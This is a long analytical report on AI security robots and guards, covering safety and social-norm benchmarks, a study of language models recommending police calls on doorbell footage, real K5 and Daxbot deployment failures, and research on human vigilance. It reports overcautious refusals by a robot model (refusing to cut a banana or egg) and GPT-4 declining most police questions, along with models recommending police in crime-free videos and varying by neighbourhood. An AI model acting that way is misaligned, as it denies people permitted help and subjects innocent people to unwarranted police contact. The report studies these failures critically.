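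Their live demonstration produced two odd refusals. The model would not approve cutting a banana, because its constitution required it to protect fragile items, or cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers attributed the first refusal to a lack of common sense and the second to a moral question on which people disagree. They accept that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one, which is very close to Fuller's position on vehicles in the park.

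### Later tests from the same laboratory

The first benchmark used still pictures and text, whereas a guard has to interpret events as they unfold. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added short generated videos and tested the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at picking the likely injury from a written scenario. On video, GPT-5 had an accuracy gap of 40% and Claude Opus 4.1 had one of 27%, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a model that correctly judges a written description of a man lying motionless at midnight may still misjudge the same scene on camera.

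The researchers also asked models for the last moment at which a robot could have stepped in to prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average. Models did much worse at applying limits written into their own instructions, such as a maximum weight for one arm, and pointed to an object that broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models of the kind that could run on a robot generally scored lower, and all of them improved with more time to reason. A security robot's designers would therefore have to trade accuracy against speed.

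Google DeepMind released its next robot models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say the new model stops a humanoid robot when somebody comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. These are the developer's claims about its own product, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its feature for detecting people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Outside the company, *EmbodiSafety* (2026) also lets a model choose to ask a clarifying question or escalate to a person.

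A robot that requests help could bring the woman in hiding to an operator's attention even when its detector identifies her as a person with certainty. A language model could report that somebody is definitely behind the car but that her reason for being there is unclear. If models did this reliably, much of the objection based on Fuller's truck would no longer apply. But the tests so far cover robots handling objects and working near people, and don't measure reliability with strangers in a car park.

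### Should the police come?

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, ran the test closest to a guard's work. They used 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras, which residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted to a neighbourhood app. Paid annotators recorded what each person was doing. They recorded a theft or break-in in 39.4% of the videos, and someone waiting at the door, leaving it or talking to the resident in the rest.

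The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In one prompt they asked whether a crime was happening, and in another whether to call the police. They ran each prompt three times. All three models are now history, but the mismatch between their answers is worth knowing about:

| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Recommended calling the police | Recommended it in crime-free videos |
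|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | about 45% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | about 45% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times in five, and its percentages exclude those refusals. In one example, it said that a person at a door was just checking or reading some papers and that there was no crime. When asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so because the papers might be someone else's post.

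A mismatch like this isn't always a mistake. The woman in the car park needs the police even though she is committing no crime, and a cautious caller might reasonably report someone who hasn't done anything yet. But more than half of the crime-free videos showed a person waiting for someone to answer the door. Claude's recommendations also had little to do with crime. In areas where white residents were not the majority, it recommended calling the police in 45.4% of videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without.

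With the activity and other factors held constant, the models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police when a video was filmed at night. This matters for the nurse, who always walks to her car in the dark.

The models' answers varied with the neighbourhood's racial makeup, though not in a consistent direction, even though the prompts did not mention the neighbourhood. In videos showing a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 64.7% of the time in majority-white areas and 51.8% of the time in other areas. After the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day and other characteristics, both GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in whiter areas. In videos without a crime, the rates before these controls were similar in both kinds of area. The wording also differed, with "casing the property" more typical of Gemini's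 answers about minority neighbourhoods and "high visibility vest" more typical of GPT-4's about white ones.

The person's skin tone, by contrast, did not make any model more likely to recommend calling the police. A hospital that checked only whether its system treated dark-skinned and light-skinned visitors alike would have missed the neighbourhood effect.

The study did not compare the models with people. Jain and colleagues think residents would be unlikely to call the police so often over nothing, but they leave that question to later research, and human observers have biases of their own. The test may also have made the models more likely to recommend calling the police. Residents had chosen to post these videos on an app mostly about crime and safety, and the prompt described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" but gave no policy on when to call. A hospital might get far fewer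 calls if its prompt said that staff could be present at all hours.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026, although it would cost little. If the problem persists, it is serious. At Gemini's rate for crime-free videos, a system would call the police on about eight of every twenty nurses going home.

### Labelling facts and labelling violations

A company might try to fix this by training its own model on labelled footage. The obvious method is to pay people to label facts, such as whether somebody is in the car park after closing, standing still or close to a vehicle. Software then combines the labels and classes anyone who meets all three conditions as loitering.

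Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, found a flaw in this method. People often agree that the facts named in a rule are present but, when asked whether the rule was broken, say it wasn't. Factual labels don't capture this leniency, so a model trained on them flags violations more readily than people do.

An annotator asked whether the nurse searching for her keys is there after hours, standing still and close to a car will answer yes to all three questions. Shown the hospital's policy and asked whether she has broken it, the same annotator would probably say no. That leniency is part of what people mean by judgement, and labelling only the facts leaves it out of the training data.

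The remedy is to show annotators the rule and ask whether each person broke it. This costs more because labels about violations go out of date whenever the hospital changes its policy, while factual labels can be reused for any number of rules. The model also learns the annotators' prejudices along with their good sense.

This finding doesn't fully explain the police-calling results. The models in that study reported far fewer crimes than the annotators did, so their answers to the factual question were too lenient if anything. Nobody had trained them on a specific rule about calling the police, either. The finding applies more directly to a vendor building a classifier for "suspicious behaviour" out of features that are easy to label.

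### Social norms and local knowledge

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out what somebody ought to do in a particular situation, using 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person wearing the camera has to weigh helping against staying safe. The model chooses the best of five actions and then the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

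When the researchers examined 100 questions closely, more than 70% of the errors came from reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene. Better cameras would therefore not prevent most of these errors. Giving models similar solved examples to consult improved their performance on new questions by about 10%, which suggests that a site could improve its system by keeping a file of past cases.

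*EgoGapBench* (2026) later added to this test a wrong option that named an action visible in the video. GPT-4o's accuracy was 42.4% with this option and 57.5% when the added option came from an unrelated video, and a Gemini model's was 32.4% and 62.6%. The models seem to have confused what somebody in the scene was doing with what the wearer should do next, as a guard would if it ran just because it saw other people running.

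*SocialReasonBench* (2026) tests several kinds of social reasoning separately. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 85.14% at recognising what people in a video intended but only 28.57% on moral dilemmas. People scored between about 85% and 93% on every kind. Recognising intentions would help a great deal with the thief and the nurse. The man sleeping in the stairwell on a freezing night is more of a moral dilemma, because his intention is obvious.

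Newer models have improved but still fall short of people. In *NormGym* (2026), which tests models through social interaction, Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of its tasks, but its joint score was between 51.3% and 55.3%, compared with 88.0% for people. The joint score evidently requires both finishing the task and respecting the norms, since a planner that did not account for norms completed every task and got a joint score of zero. A language model given the norms in advance scored about 90%.

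This comparison is the most useful one for a site manager because it suggests that a model can follow a local norm more easily than it can find out what the norm is. A new guard has the same difficulty, but his colleagues tell him. For a model, the hospital would have to write down that porters smoke behind the generator at midnight and that nobody minds. A model offered as an alternative to rule-following would therefore still need written post orders, and better ones than most sites have.

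| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues: right action and right reason | 53.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92.4% |
| *SocialReasonBench*: moral dilemmas | 28.57% (GPT-4o) | about 85–93% |
| *What's the Catch?*: noticing events out of order | at most 70% | 75.0–91.7% |
| *NormGym*: joint score | 51.3–55.3% (Claude Opus 5) | 88.0% |

*CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,950 videos for research on anomalies, meaning events that depart from what is normal. It separates events that are wrong almost anywhere, such as vandalism, from events that depend on context, such as jaywalking, since crossing the road on a green light is normal. The researchers called existing models' performance "far from satisfactory", but a model they trained for the task beat those models by over 24% on average. That result supports the view that models can learn context, but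 the benchmark's published results are hard to judge without a human score for comparison.

Much of what a guard knows applies to only one site. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (2026) argues that recent systems respond to familiar kinds of trouble rather than to departures from what is normal at a particular place. Such a system would probably spot a fistfight in a hospital car park, but it would be less likely to notice that a fire door is open when staff always keep it shut.

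### From test clips to a night on patrol

In nearly all these tests, a researcher chooses a clip in which something happens and asks the model about it. On patrol, almost nothing happens, and nobody tells the model which ten seconds to examine. A model could score 90% on a test where half the clips show crimes and still overwhelm its operator with false alarms at a site where one visitor in 5,000 is a thief. A site manager needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary nights to predict the number of alarms, and none of these benchmarks measures it.

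Speed is uncertain too. Mustafa and Husain report that every pipeline they tried processed a minute of footage in under 39 seconds. That is fast enough for reviewing recordings, but a theft that takes forty seconds could be over before the system responds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that safety responses are tested in simulation or on recorded video, without end-to-end timing on actual robots. It also reports no known benchmark that follows real robots and real users over repeated sessions, although a guard gets to know people like the nurse through repeated contact.

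The newest models still overlook hazards that nobody has listed for them. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water and one controlled by GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. A patrol robot that only rolls and talks can't make those mistakes, but they are a reason to doubt that a model will supply whatever common sense the written policy leaves out.

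A benchmark also cannot determine how much authority the machine should have. *ARC* (2026) was written by people who promote their own certification scheme, but it makes the fair point that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Somebody at the hospital has to decide whether the model may call the police by itself, even if it proves very good at identifying when a call is needed.

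Intruders will also adapt. A thief learns the length of the timer in a fixed rule, and he can buy scrubs and a lanyard if a model is lenient towards people wearing them. Human guards fall for this disguise too, but a guard who is fooled one day may recognise the man the next, while a model that receives only the current frames and the policy will not.

The hospital could tighten the wording of its policy, but a new sentence about lanyards might also change how the model treats visitors or porters. A manager can tell whom a change to a hand-written rule will affect by reading it, but can only find out how an edit affects the model by trying it. The manager can rerun last month's recordings after each edit, but these will show hundreds of nurses and probably no woman hiding from an attacker.

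## What security robots have got wrong in service

Security robots have worked in public places for more than a decade, and their failures there can expose problems that test clips leave out. Most of the best-known incidents had mundane causes, such as a skidding wheel or an emergency button that didn't reach the police, although people often cite them as proof that a machine cannot judge a situation.

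### The emergency button in Huntington Park

In 2019 a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles. The local police had been leasing a K5 robot marked "POLICE" to patrol the park since June. According to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency alert button. It told her to "step out of the way". She kept pressing, then crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face, but got no answer.

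Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman left on a stretcher with her head bleeding. Meanwhile, the robot continued along its programmed route, playing a tune and stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said calls from the button went to Knightscope because his department was still working out its procedures. Knightscope also had sole access to the live video.

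A short rule would have been enough in this incident: if somebody presses the emergency button, stop moving and call the police dispatcher. The button is there so that the robot doesn't have to interpret the situation, and by pressing it Guebara had already judged that something was wrong. A human guard would have seen a frightened woman and heard a fight, and would not have asked her to move. The robot's phrase sounds like a stock response to somebody blocking its path, though nobody has confirmed what triggered it.

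The decision to route the calls to Knightscope therefore explains more of the failure than the robot's lack of understanding does, but not all of it. A Knightscope employee could have answered and called 911 for Guebara. She heard ringing, and nothing in her account suggests that anyone picked up.

The design also misled her. A machine marked "POLICE" with an emergency button on it gives a visitor good reason to think the button calls the police, and no sign in the park told her otherwise. Lozano said he had put up no signs because he did not want to advertise features that weren't working yet, but visitors could still see the button. A Knightscope executive, Stacey Stephens, confirmed to NBC News that the public's uncertainty about what the robot can do helps deter crime. But a bystander who overestimates the robot may lose time she needs to call an ambulance. Another visitor asked the reporters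 whether she should still call 911.

The police also gave Huntington Park's city council an inflated description of the robot. In a staff report that MuckRock obtained through a records request, they said it could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal" (*Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*). The method described only compares the faces, number plates and smartphones that the robot detects with a blacklist, and alerts the police to any match. A match does not depend on what a person is doing, so the system would flag a listed man who had come to play basketball but not an unlisted man who was starting a fight.

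The AI Incident Database's entry *Incident 77* lists the nature of the problem as "unknown/unclear". An automatic classification on the same page lists the AI as the cause and the problem as a lack of capability or robustness. This leaves out the most important decision, which was to put the robot among the public before its button was connected to the police. Knutsson's *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* reports that a later K5 in Dublin, Ohio, had a button that could connect people with dispatchers. The fault was therefore easy enough to correct without improving the robot's judgement.

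### A toddler and a fountain

On 7 July 2016 a Knightscope K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reports both accounts. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down, and that it kept moving and ran over his right foot. Knightscope said that the robot veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its front quarter, and that it stopped before he fell. He had a scraped leg and some swelling. The centre suspended its robots while it investigated, according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*.

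Knightscope said that the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and that its motors did not show the fault an obstacle would cause. If the robot did run over the boy's foot, the sensors missed the contact.

Even by Knightscope's account, the robot treated a toddler as an obstacle to steer around. A human guard knows that small children change direction without warning and gives them more room. A designer could put much of that knowledge into a rule, such as "stop and wait if a child is within two metres". But the robot would need to recognise children reliably, and it would often stand still, because children like to follow these machines. In Huntington Park, they followed the robot on its rounds and stroked it.

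The company added that its K5s had covered more than 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours without any reported incidents. The average of about 0.7 miles an hour is plausible for a machine that usually travels at 1 mile an hour. But the record is weaker evidence of safety if any incidents went unreported, and the boy's parents said that a security guard had told them the robot had hurt another child a few days earlier.

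In July 2017 another K5 rolled into a fountain at Washington Harbour, a shopping and office complex in Washington, D.C. Knightscope investigated and blamed loose bricks. The robot had software for detecting wheel slip and a separate system for detecting drops. A Knightscope vice-president told Robitzski, in *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*, that the slip software failed to detect a skid on the loose surface, which made the drop-detection system unsuitable. The robot needed better information about its wheels and the edge of the water. It did not have to judge a person or apply a site rule, so the case, though often cited in articles about robot guards, has no bearing on situational judgement.

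Both accidents involved older K5 hardware. The robot weighed about 300 pounds then and 420 by 2024, and its sensors may have changed too. But it still had trouble navigating in 2024.

### Door alarms at San Antonio airport

San Antonio International Airport planned to use its K5 for the narrower job of helping staff respond to door alarms. Staff regularly set these off by opening doors in secure areas when they shouldn't, and federal rules require someone to respond to each alarm. According to the San Antonio Report, the airport's director told the city council in February 2024 that the robot would connect with the airport's command centre, where an official could look at the badge of whoever had opened the door and check that they had clearance.

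This case is close to ideal for dividing work between a machine and a person, because the robot would keep away from the public and the official would make the only decision. The council approved the contract by 7 votes to 3. It is worth $109,000 over five years, starting with one year at $21,000, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024).

The airport gave up on the robot after a one-month test. A spokesperson told Proof News, whose investigation 404 Media published, that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Knutsson adds that the camera had trouble focusing and the live video and audio feeds were unreliable. Without response times, nobody outside the airport can tell how long the robot took to reach the door.

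This trial would have failed even if the robot's model had excellent judgement, because the robot couldn't reliably send a clear picture of a badge to the person in the command centre who was ready to judge it. A fixed camera and intercom at each door would have avoided the navigation problem, and the airport already used plenty of fixed equipment elsewhere.

### An onlooker in Tempe

The robots at IDEA Tempe, a mixed-use campus in Arizona, came from the Oregon company Daxbot. Adam Pioth visited them often and posted videos of the encounters. In one that went viral, he outwits a robot that has ordered him to "leave the premises". Phoenix New Times (2025) also describes a video in which he hides from a robot and puts a sticker on it. Police later stopped and questioned him because somebody had accused him of trespassing and damaging the robots.

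It is hard to tell whether the robot was wrong to order Pioth to leave, because the campus is private property and its owner may have wanted him gone. If so, the robot identified the right person but had no way to make him obey. The robot is also easy to hide from, because it moves slowly and its camera sits at one height. A second camera on a wall would help. Fixing these problems would not require the robot to understand anything about Pioth.

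A human guard who met Pioth on every shift would know after a few nights that he was an enthusiast who liked filming robots, and could decide to tolerate him, talk to him or ban him. Repeating an order to leave at each meeting involves no such discretion. Pioth told Proof News that the robots eventually stopped shouting at him, and would instead stop, look at him and go on slowly. Someone may have changed a setting or recognised him.

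It is also unclear whether a machine decided to order Pioth off the campus. In Salem, Oregon, another Daxbot site, trained staff start monitoring live when the robot detects a person, according to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). If Tempe had the same arrangement, a human operator may have given the order through the loudspeaker, even though people laughed at the video as a robot's failure.

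### Why contracts end

In August 2026, Proof News counted at least 21 robot deployments, at least 13 of which had ended. It contacted contract holders and searched news articles to reach that count, which Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) describes as covering the United States. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

The count of 13 out of 21 leaves out many robots, so 62% is not a reliable failure rate. Knightscope alone had 23 customers and 52 machines in mid-2020, according to a company filing quoted by IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance. A single casino operator had Knightscope robots at ten properties by September 2024, according to the company. News articles are more likely to mention a city's robot than a warehouse's, and are also more likely to mention robots that have accidents, such as falling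 into a fountain. Private customers can also cancel without publicity, so the true share could be higher or lower.

A cancelled contract doesn't prove that the robot made an error. *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash* (Morris, 2021) reports that New York's police returned a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry about privacy and displays of force. The San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, withdrew its K5 robot after a widely shared article described the robot as a way to deter homeless encampments. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) quotes the shelter as saying that it had received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism. People objected to the robot's purpose, and it may have worked exactly as the shelter intended.

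Other robots were poorly suited to their sites. A K5 spent several months in the Times Square subway station, where police officers had to accompany it. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* notes that the K5 cannot climb stairs.

Dublin had a Knightscope K5 in a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until 12 May 2026. The robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. A spokeswoman gave a vague reason for ending the pilot, telling Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, that the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". The city also paid for a second robot, for a park, but never deployed it. After an expected refund from Knightscope, the pilot will have cost $67,548.

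Zero incidents could mean that the robot missed crimes, that it scared criminals away, or that very little happens in that garage. According to Knutsson, the city collected no other performance figures, so it can't tell which. The city also added gate arms and mirrors to the garage, which help with specific problems such as cars entering without permission and drivers being unable to see round corners.

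### Evidence that the robots help

Huntington Park kept its robot. In August 2024 the police renewed the contract for a sixth year, and Knightscope quoted Lozano as saying that the robot had been very beneficial to the department's monitoring of public spaces. The city also has some of the best figures in the public record, in an analysis that its police gave the council and that the company reprinted in Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020):

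| Police activity at Salt Lake Park | June–December 2018, no robot | June–December 2019, with robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded entries | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

The fall in crime reports is probably too large to be luck. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the incidents were independent of one another, a split at least as uneven as 48 to 26 would come up roughly one time in 70. But something other than the robot may have changed the rate. The city leased the robot because residents were worried about safety in the park, so 2018 may have been an unusually bad year, after which crime would have fallen anyway. Construction of an aquatics centre in 2019 blocked part of the robot's route and may also have kept visitors away. Citations also depend on how many officers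 are present, and the police may have visited less often once they had a robot in the park.

According to the analysis, the robot was "operating at full capacity" from June to December 2019, when Guebara pressed the button. Knightscope also writes in its article that people in the park can use the button to reach police dispatchers immediately. That may have been true by February 2020, when the article appeared, but it was not true for Guebara.

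An Atlanta property manager who uses robot dogs from Undaunted told reporters that people used to gather in the car park after hours to sell drugs, break into cars and play loud music, according to IBTimes UK. A tenant said that she felt safer and no longer heard gunshots or screaming. Their accounts deserve some weight, since they know the place better than a visiting researcher would. But the manager chose the product, and his account includes no count of break-ins before and after the robots arrived and no comparison site. The people he describes may have moved to another car park. The robots also have remote operators, so any improvement can't be credited to the robots alone.

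Salem put Daxbots in a downtown parking garage in February 2026 to reduce trespassing, vandalism and drifting (skidding a car sideways). A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints were "drastically down", but he was describing the period after the trial ended in April, when the robots had gone. He said the drop might be a lasting effect of their patrols, but could also be the result of traffic-calming devices. Salem Reporter had noted that earlier speed bumps did not solve the problem. The trial was planned alongside another $60,000 in safety measures, according to Daxbot's *New security robot will patrol Pringle Parkade in Salem* (2025), a summary of a newspaper report. To isolate the robots' effect, Salem would have needed a second garage with those measures and no robots. The city said it stopped the trial because it lacked further funding.

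ASIS International describes a security robot that detected a strong heat signal from a kiosk in a closed shopping centre. The robot alerted the command centre, which sent a guard, who found a curling iron left plugged in. A guard walking past in the dark could easily have missed it. The robot needed only a heat sensor and a rule about hot objects after closing time, so the case supports rule-following, though a single success doesn't show how often robots help in this way.

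### The missing figures

None of these accounts includes the numbers needed to compare a robot with a guard, or with another robot.

An error count means little without the number of hours the robots patrolled. Two collisions would be alarming in 500 hours but might not be in 500,000. Salem scheduled its robots from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., but a schedule doesn't show how much of those 15 hours a robot spent charging, stuck or facing a wall.

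The press coverage of Dublin and Atlanta also omits false-alarm rates. The robot in the earlier example of a busy site produced about 50 false alarms a night, which would exhaust its operator. From this coverage, readers couldn't distinguish a robot like that from one that produced a single false alarm a month.

Misses are harder to count because the robot's log doesn't record them. A site learns of a miss only when a victim reports the crime, someone reviews the footage, or a tester poses as an intruder. Dublin's count of zero would be much more informative if the city had sent ten people into the garage to behave suspiciously and counted how many the robot noticed.

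Students at Carnegie Mellon University published figures of this kind for a patrol-robot prototype, and their results show why it helps to give misses separately. In Carnegie Mellon University's *System Performance*, the requirement was to detect more than 95% of the human skeletons in view, meaning the outlines of joints and limbs that the software draws over a person. Precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 100%. Recall, the share of what was there that it found, was 94.4%, just short of the requirement. A combined score called F1 came to

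2 × 1.00 × 0.944 ÷ (1.00 + 0.944) = 0.971,

which is above 0.95. A buyer who saw only the combined score would think the system had passed. These were test images with nobody hidden from view, so they still wouldn't predict what the robot would miss on a wet night among parked cars.

Nearly all the evidence that security robots help comes from people with a stake in the result. Vendors want to sell robots, and police chiefs and property managers who have paid for one don't want to have wasted the money. An independent trial would define success before the robot arrives, which would also prevent the same result from being counted both for and against it. In Huntington Park, the police took a fall in crime reports as a sign that their robot worked, while journalists covering the robot in Dublin took the absence of criminal cases as a sign that it didn't.

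### What would have prevented the errors

| What went wrong | Where | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency call didn't reach the police | Huntington Park | A better rule for the button, tested before launch |
| The robot misread the ground or missed a collision | Washington, Stanford | Better perception |
| The robot veered around a toddler | Stanford | A rule to stop near children, and perception good enough to apply it |
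| The robot got lost or sent poor video | San Antonio | Better perception and communications |
| A man hid from the camera | Tempe | Better perception, or a second camera |
| The robot kept ordering a harmless regular to leave | Tempe | Judgement, if the owner was willing to tolerate him |
| The public objected to the robot's purpose | San Francisco | Judgement by the owner before deployment |

Most of the rows concern perception or a rule that would have been easy to write. Only the last two clearly call for judgement, and in San Francisco that judgement belonged to the people who decided what the robot was for. A robot that could tell a sleeping man from a burglar would still have moved the man on if its owner wanted him gone.

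Judgement matters in guarding, even if few of the known failures involve it. Vendors have mostly left the difficult decisions to people, so their robots have had few chances to get them wrong. Errors of judgement are also much harder to notice than a robot falling into a fountain. The school gun alerts became news because armed police and a lockdown followed. If a robot ordered the woman out from behind the car, its log would show only that it detected a person, gave a warning and the person left, and the site manager would probably count that as a success.

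## How well human guards judge

A robot that forced the woman out from behind the car would have failed her, but a human guard might have done the same. All four views depend on assumptions about how well human guards judge situations. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, mostly on people whose job is to watch screens.

### Predicting trouble from a screen

Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004), in *What happens next?*, showed 100 scenes from British street cameras to 50 untrained people and 50 professional observers, who used a six-point scale to predict whether crime would follow. Eighteen scenes led to a fight or vandalism. Another 18 resembled those as closely as possible but led to neither, and the other 64 were ordinary street life.

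Viewers could tell scenes that led to crime from both ordinary scenes and lookalikes. Telling them from the lookalikes is more impressive, because it would be hard to separate such matched scenes with a rule based on place, time and the number of people present. Gestures and body position were the most useful clues. This is good evidence for the case against fixed rules, since people evidently pick up something about intentions that zones and timers don't measure.

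The professionals did about as well as the untrained viewers. But most of the professionals were men, and a second experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task, so having mostly men in that group may have hidden a benefit from experience. If there was no such benefit, most adults already have the skill when they start the job, and guard companies add little to it.

As with the models' test clips, the conditions were easier than those of a night shift, because nearly one scene in five led to a crime and viewers knew to look for trouble.

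Training seems to change how operators watch footage. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013) tracked people's eye movements while they watched real CCTV footage and rated how suspicious it was. Trained operators agreed more with one another than untrained viewers did, both in where they looked and in what they found suspicious. According to the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, Howard thinks operators choose to take in more visual information to reduce ambiguity before they decide. That habit would be useful to someone deciding whether to speak to the woman in hiding.

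Agreement among operators is weaker evidence of skill than accuracy, because operators who shared a prejudice would also look at the same people and find them suspicious.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

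Watching a clock hand is more monotonous than watching a car park, so guards' attention may not decline in exactly the same pattern. But *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists CCTV monitoring and airport baggage screening among the jobs in which attention declines in this way. If guards' attention does show the same steep early drop, a guard on an eight-hour shift works most of the night after it has happened.

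Psychologists disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at seeing the signal, or they may see it about as well but want more evidence before they report it. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent work that favours the second explanation, combined with moments when attention lapses altogether. The difference matters to site managers because better instructions or incentives might help a guard who has become reluctant to report, while one whose attention has lapsed probably needs a break.

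### Why people miss rare threats

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even over a short session. In the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

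*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people shifted strongly towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, but it found no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from a harmless object.

A hypothetical example shows how misses can multiply while eyesight stays the same. Suppose that each bag gives a screener some amount of evidence that it contains a weapon. The evidence varies around 0 for harmless bags and around d for bags with weapons, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The screener reports a weapon when the evidence exceeds a threshold t. If Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, then

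miss rate = Φ(t − d), and false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t).

Let d be 3. A threshold of 1.52 gives Wolfe's lower miss rate of 7%, and a threshold of 2.48 gives the higher one of 30%. The screener sees equally well in both cases. Among 1,000 bags, of which 10 contain weapons, the average results are:

| | Threshold 1.52 | Threshold 2.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons missed | 0.7 | 3 |
| False alarms | 63 | 7 |
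| All errors | 64 | 10 |

The stricter threshold produces far fewer total errors, so someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose it, but it is a terrible choice if one of the three missed weapons is a bomb. Screeners may therefore gradually come to miss threats by responding sensibly to the bags they see.

Professionals show the low-prevalence effect too. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and experts such as radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. But the experiments may exaggerate it. The shift was larger when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, which guards rarely learn, and smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias. The experiments may also understate the effect,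 because few used targets rarer than 1%, whereas a real site might have one thief among thousands of visitors.

Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite mistake. In experiments where people sort items one at a time, they can respond to a category becoming rarer by including items they would earlier have left out. If guards did the same, a guard on a quiet site might start to find ordinary visitors suspicious. Caruso and colleagues say that this broadening has not reliably appeared in search tasks, where withholding feedback tends only to weaken the shift towards answering "nothing there".

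One remedy has worked in the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues showed observers long stretches of images in which targets were rare, interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and observers received feedback. Observers remained more willing to report targets after the bursts. A control room could do something similar with staged clips of intruders.

### Undercover tests at airports

In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). In one test, an investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

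The small number of tests hardly matters with a failure rate of 96%, because the plausible range is still roughly 88% to 99% if the tests were independent. CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reports that officials confirmed the leaked figure to the press, but the number of tests and their results are classified.

Accounts of who did the testing conflict. Fishel and colleagues describe expert "Red Teams" and quote a former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, as saying its testers were "super terrorists" who knew every procedure. If such experts had run the 2015 tests, the result would be weak evidence of how well screeners catch an ordinary smuggler. But Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, testified to Congress in *TSA* that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. He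 was in charge of them, so his account is probably more reliable.

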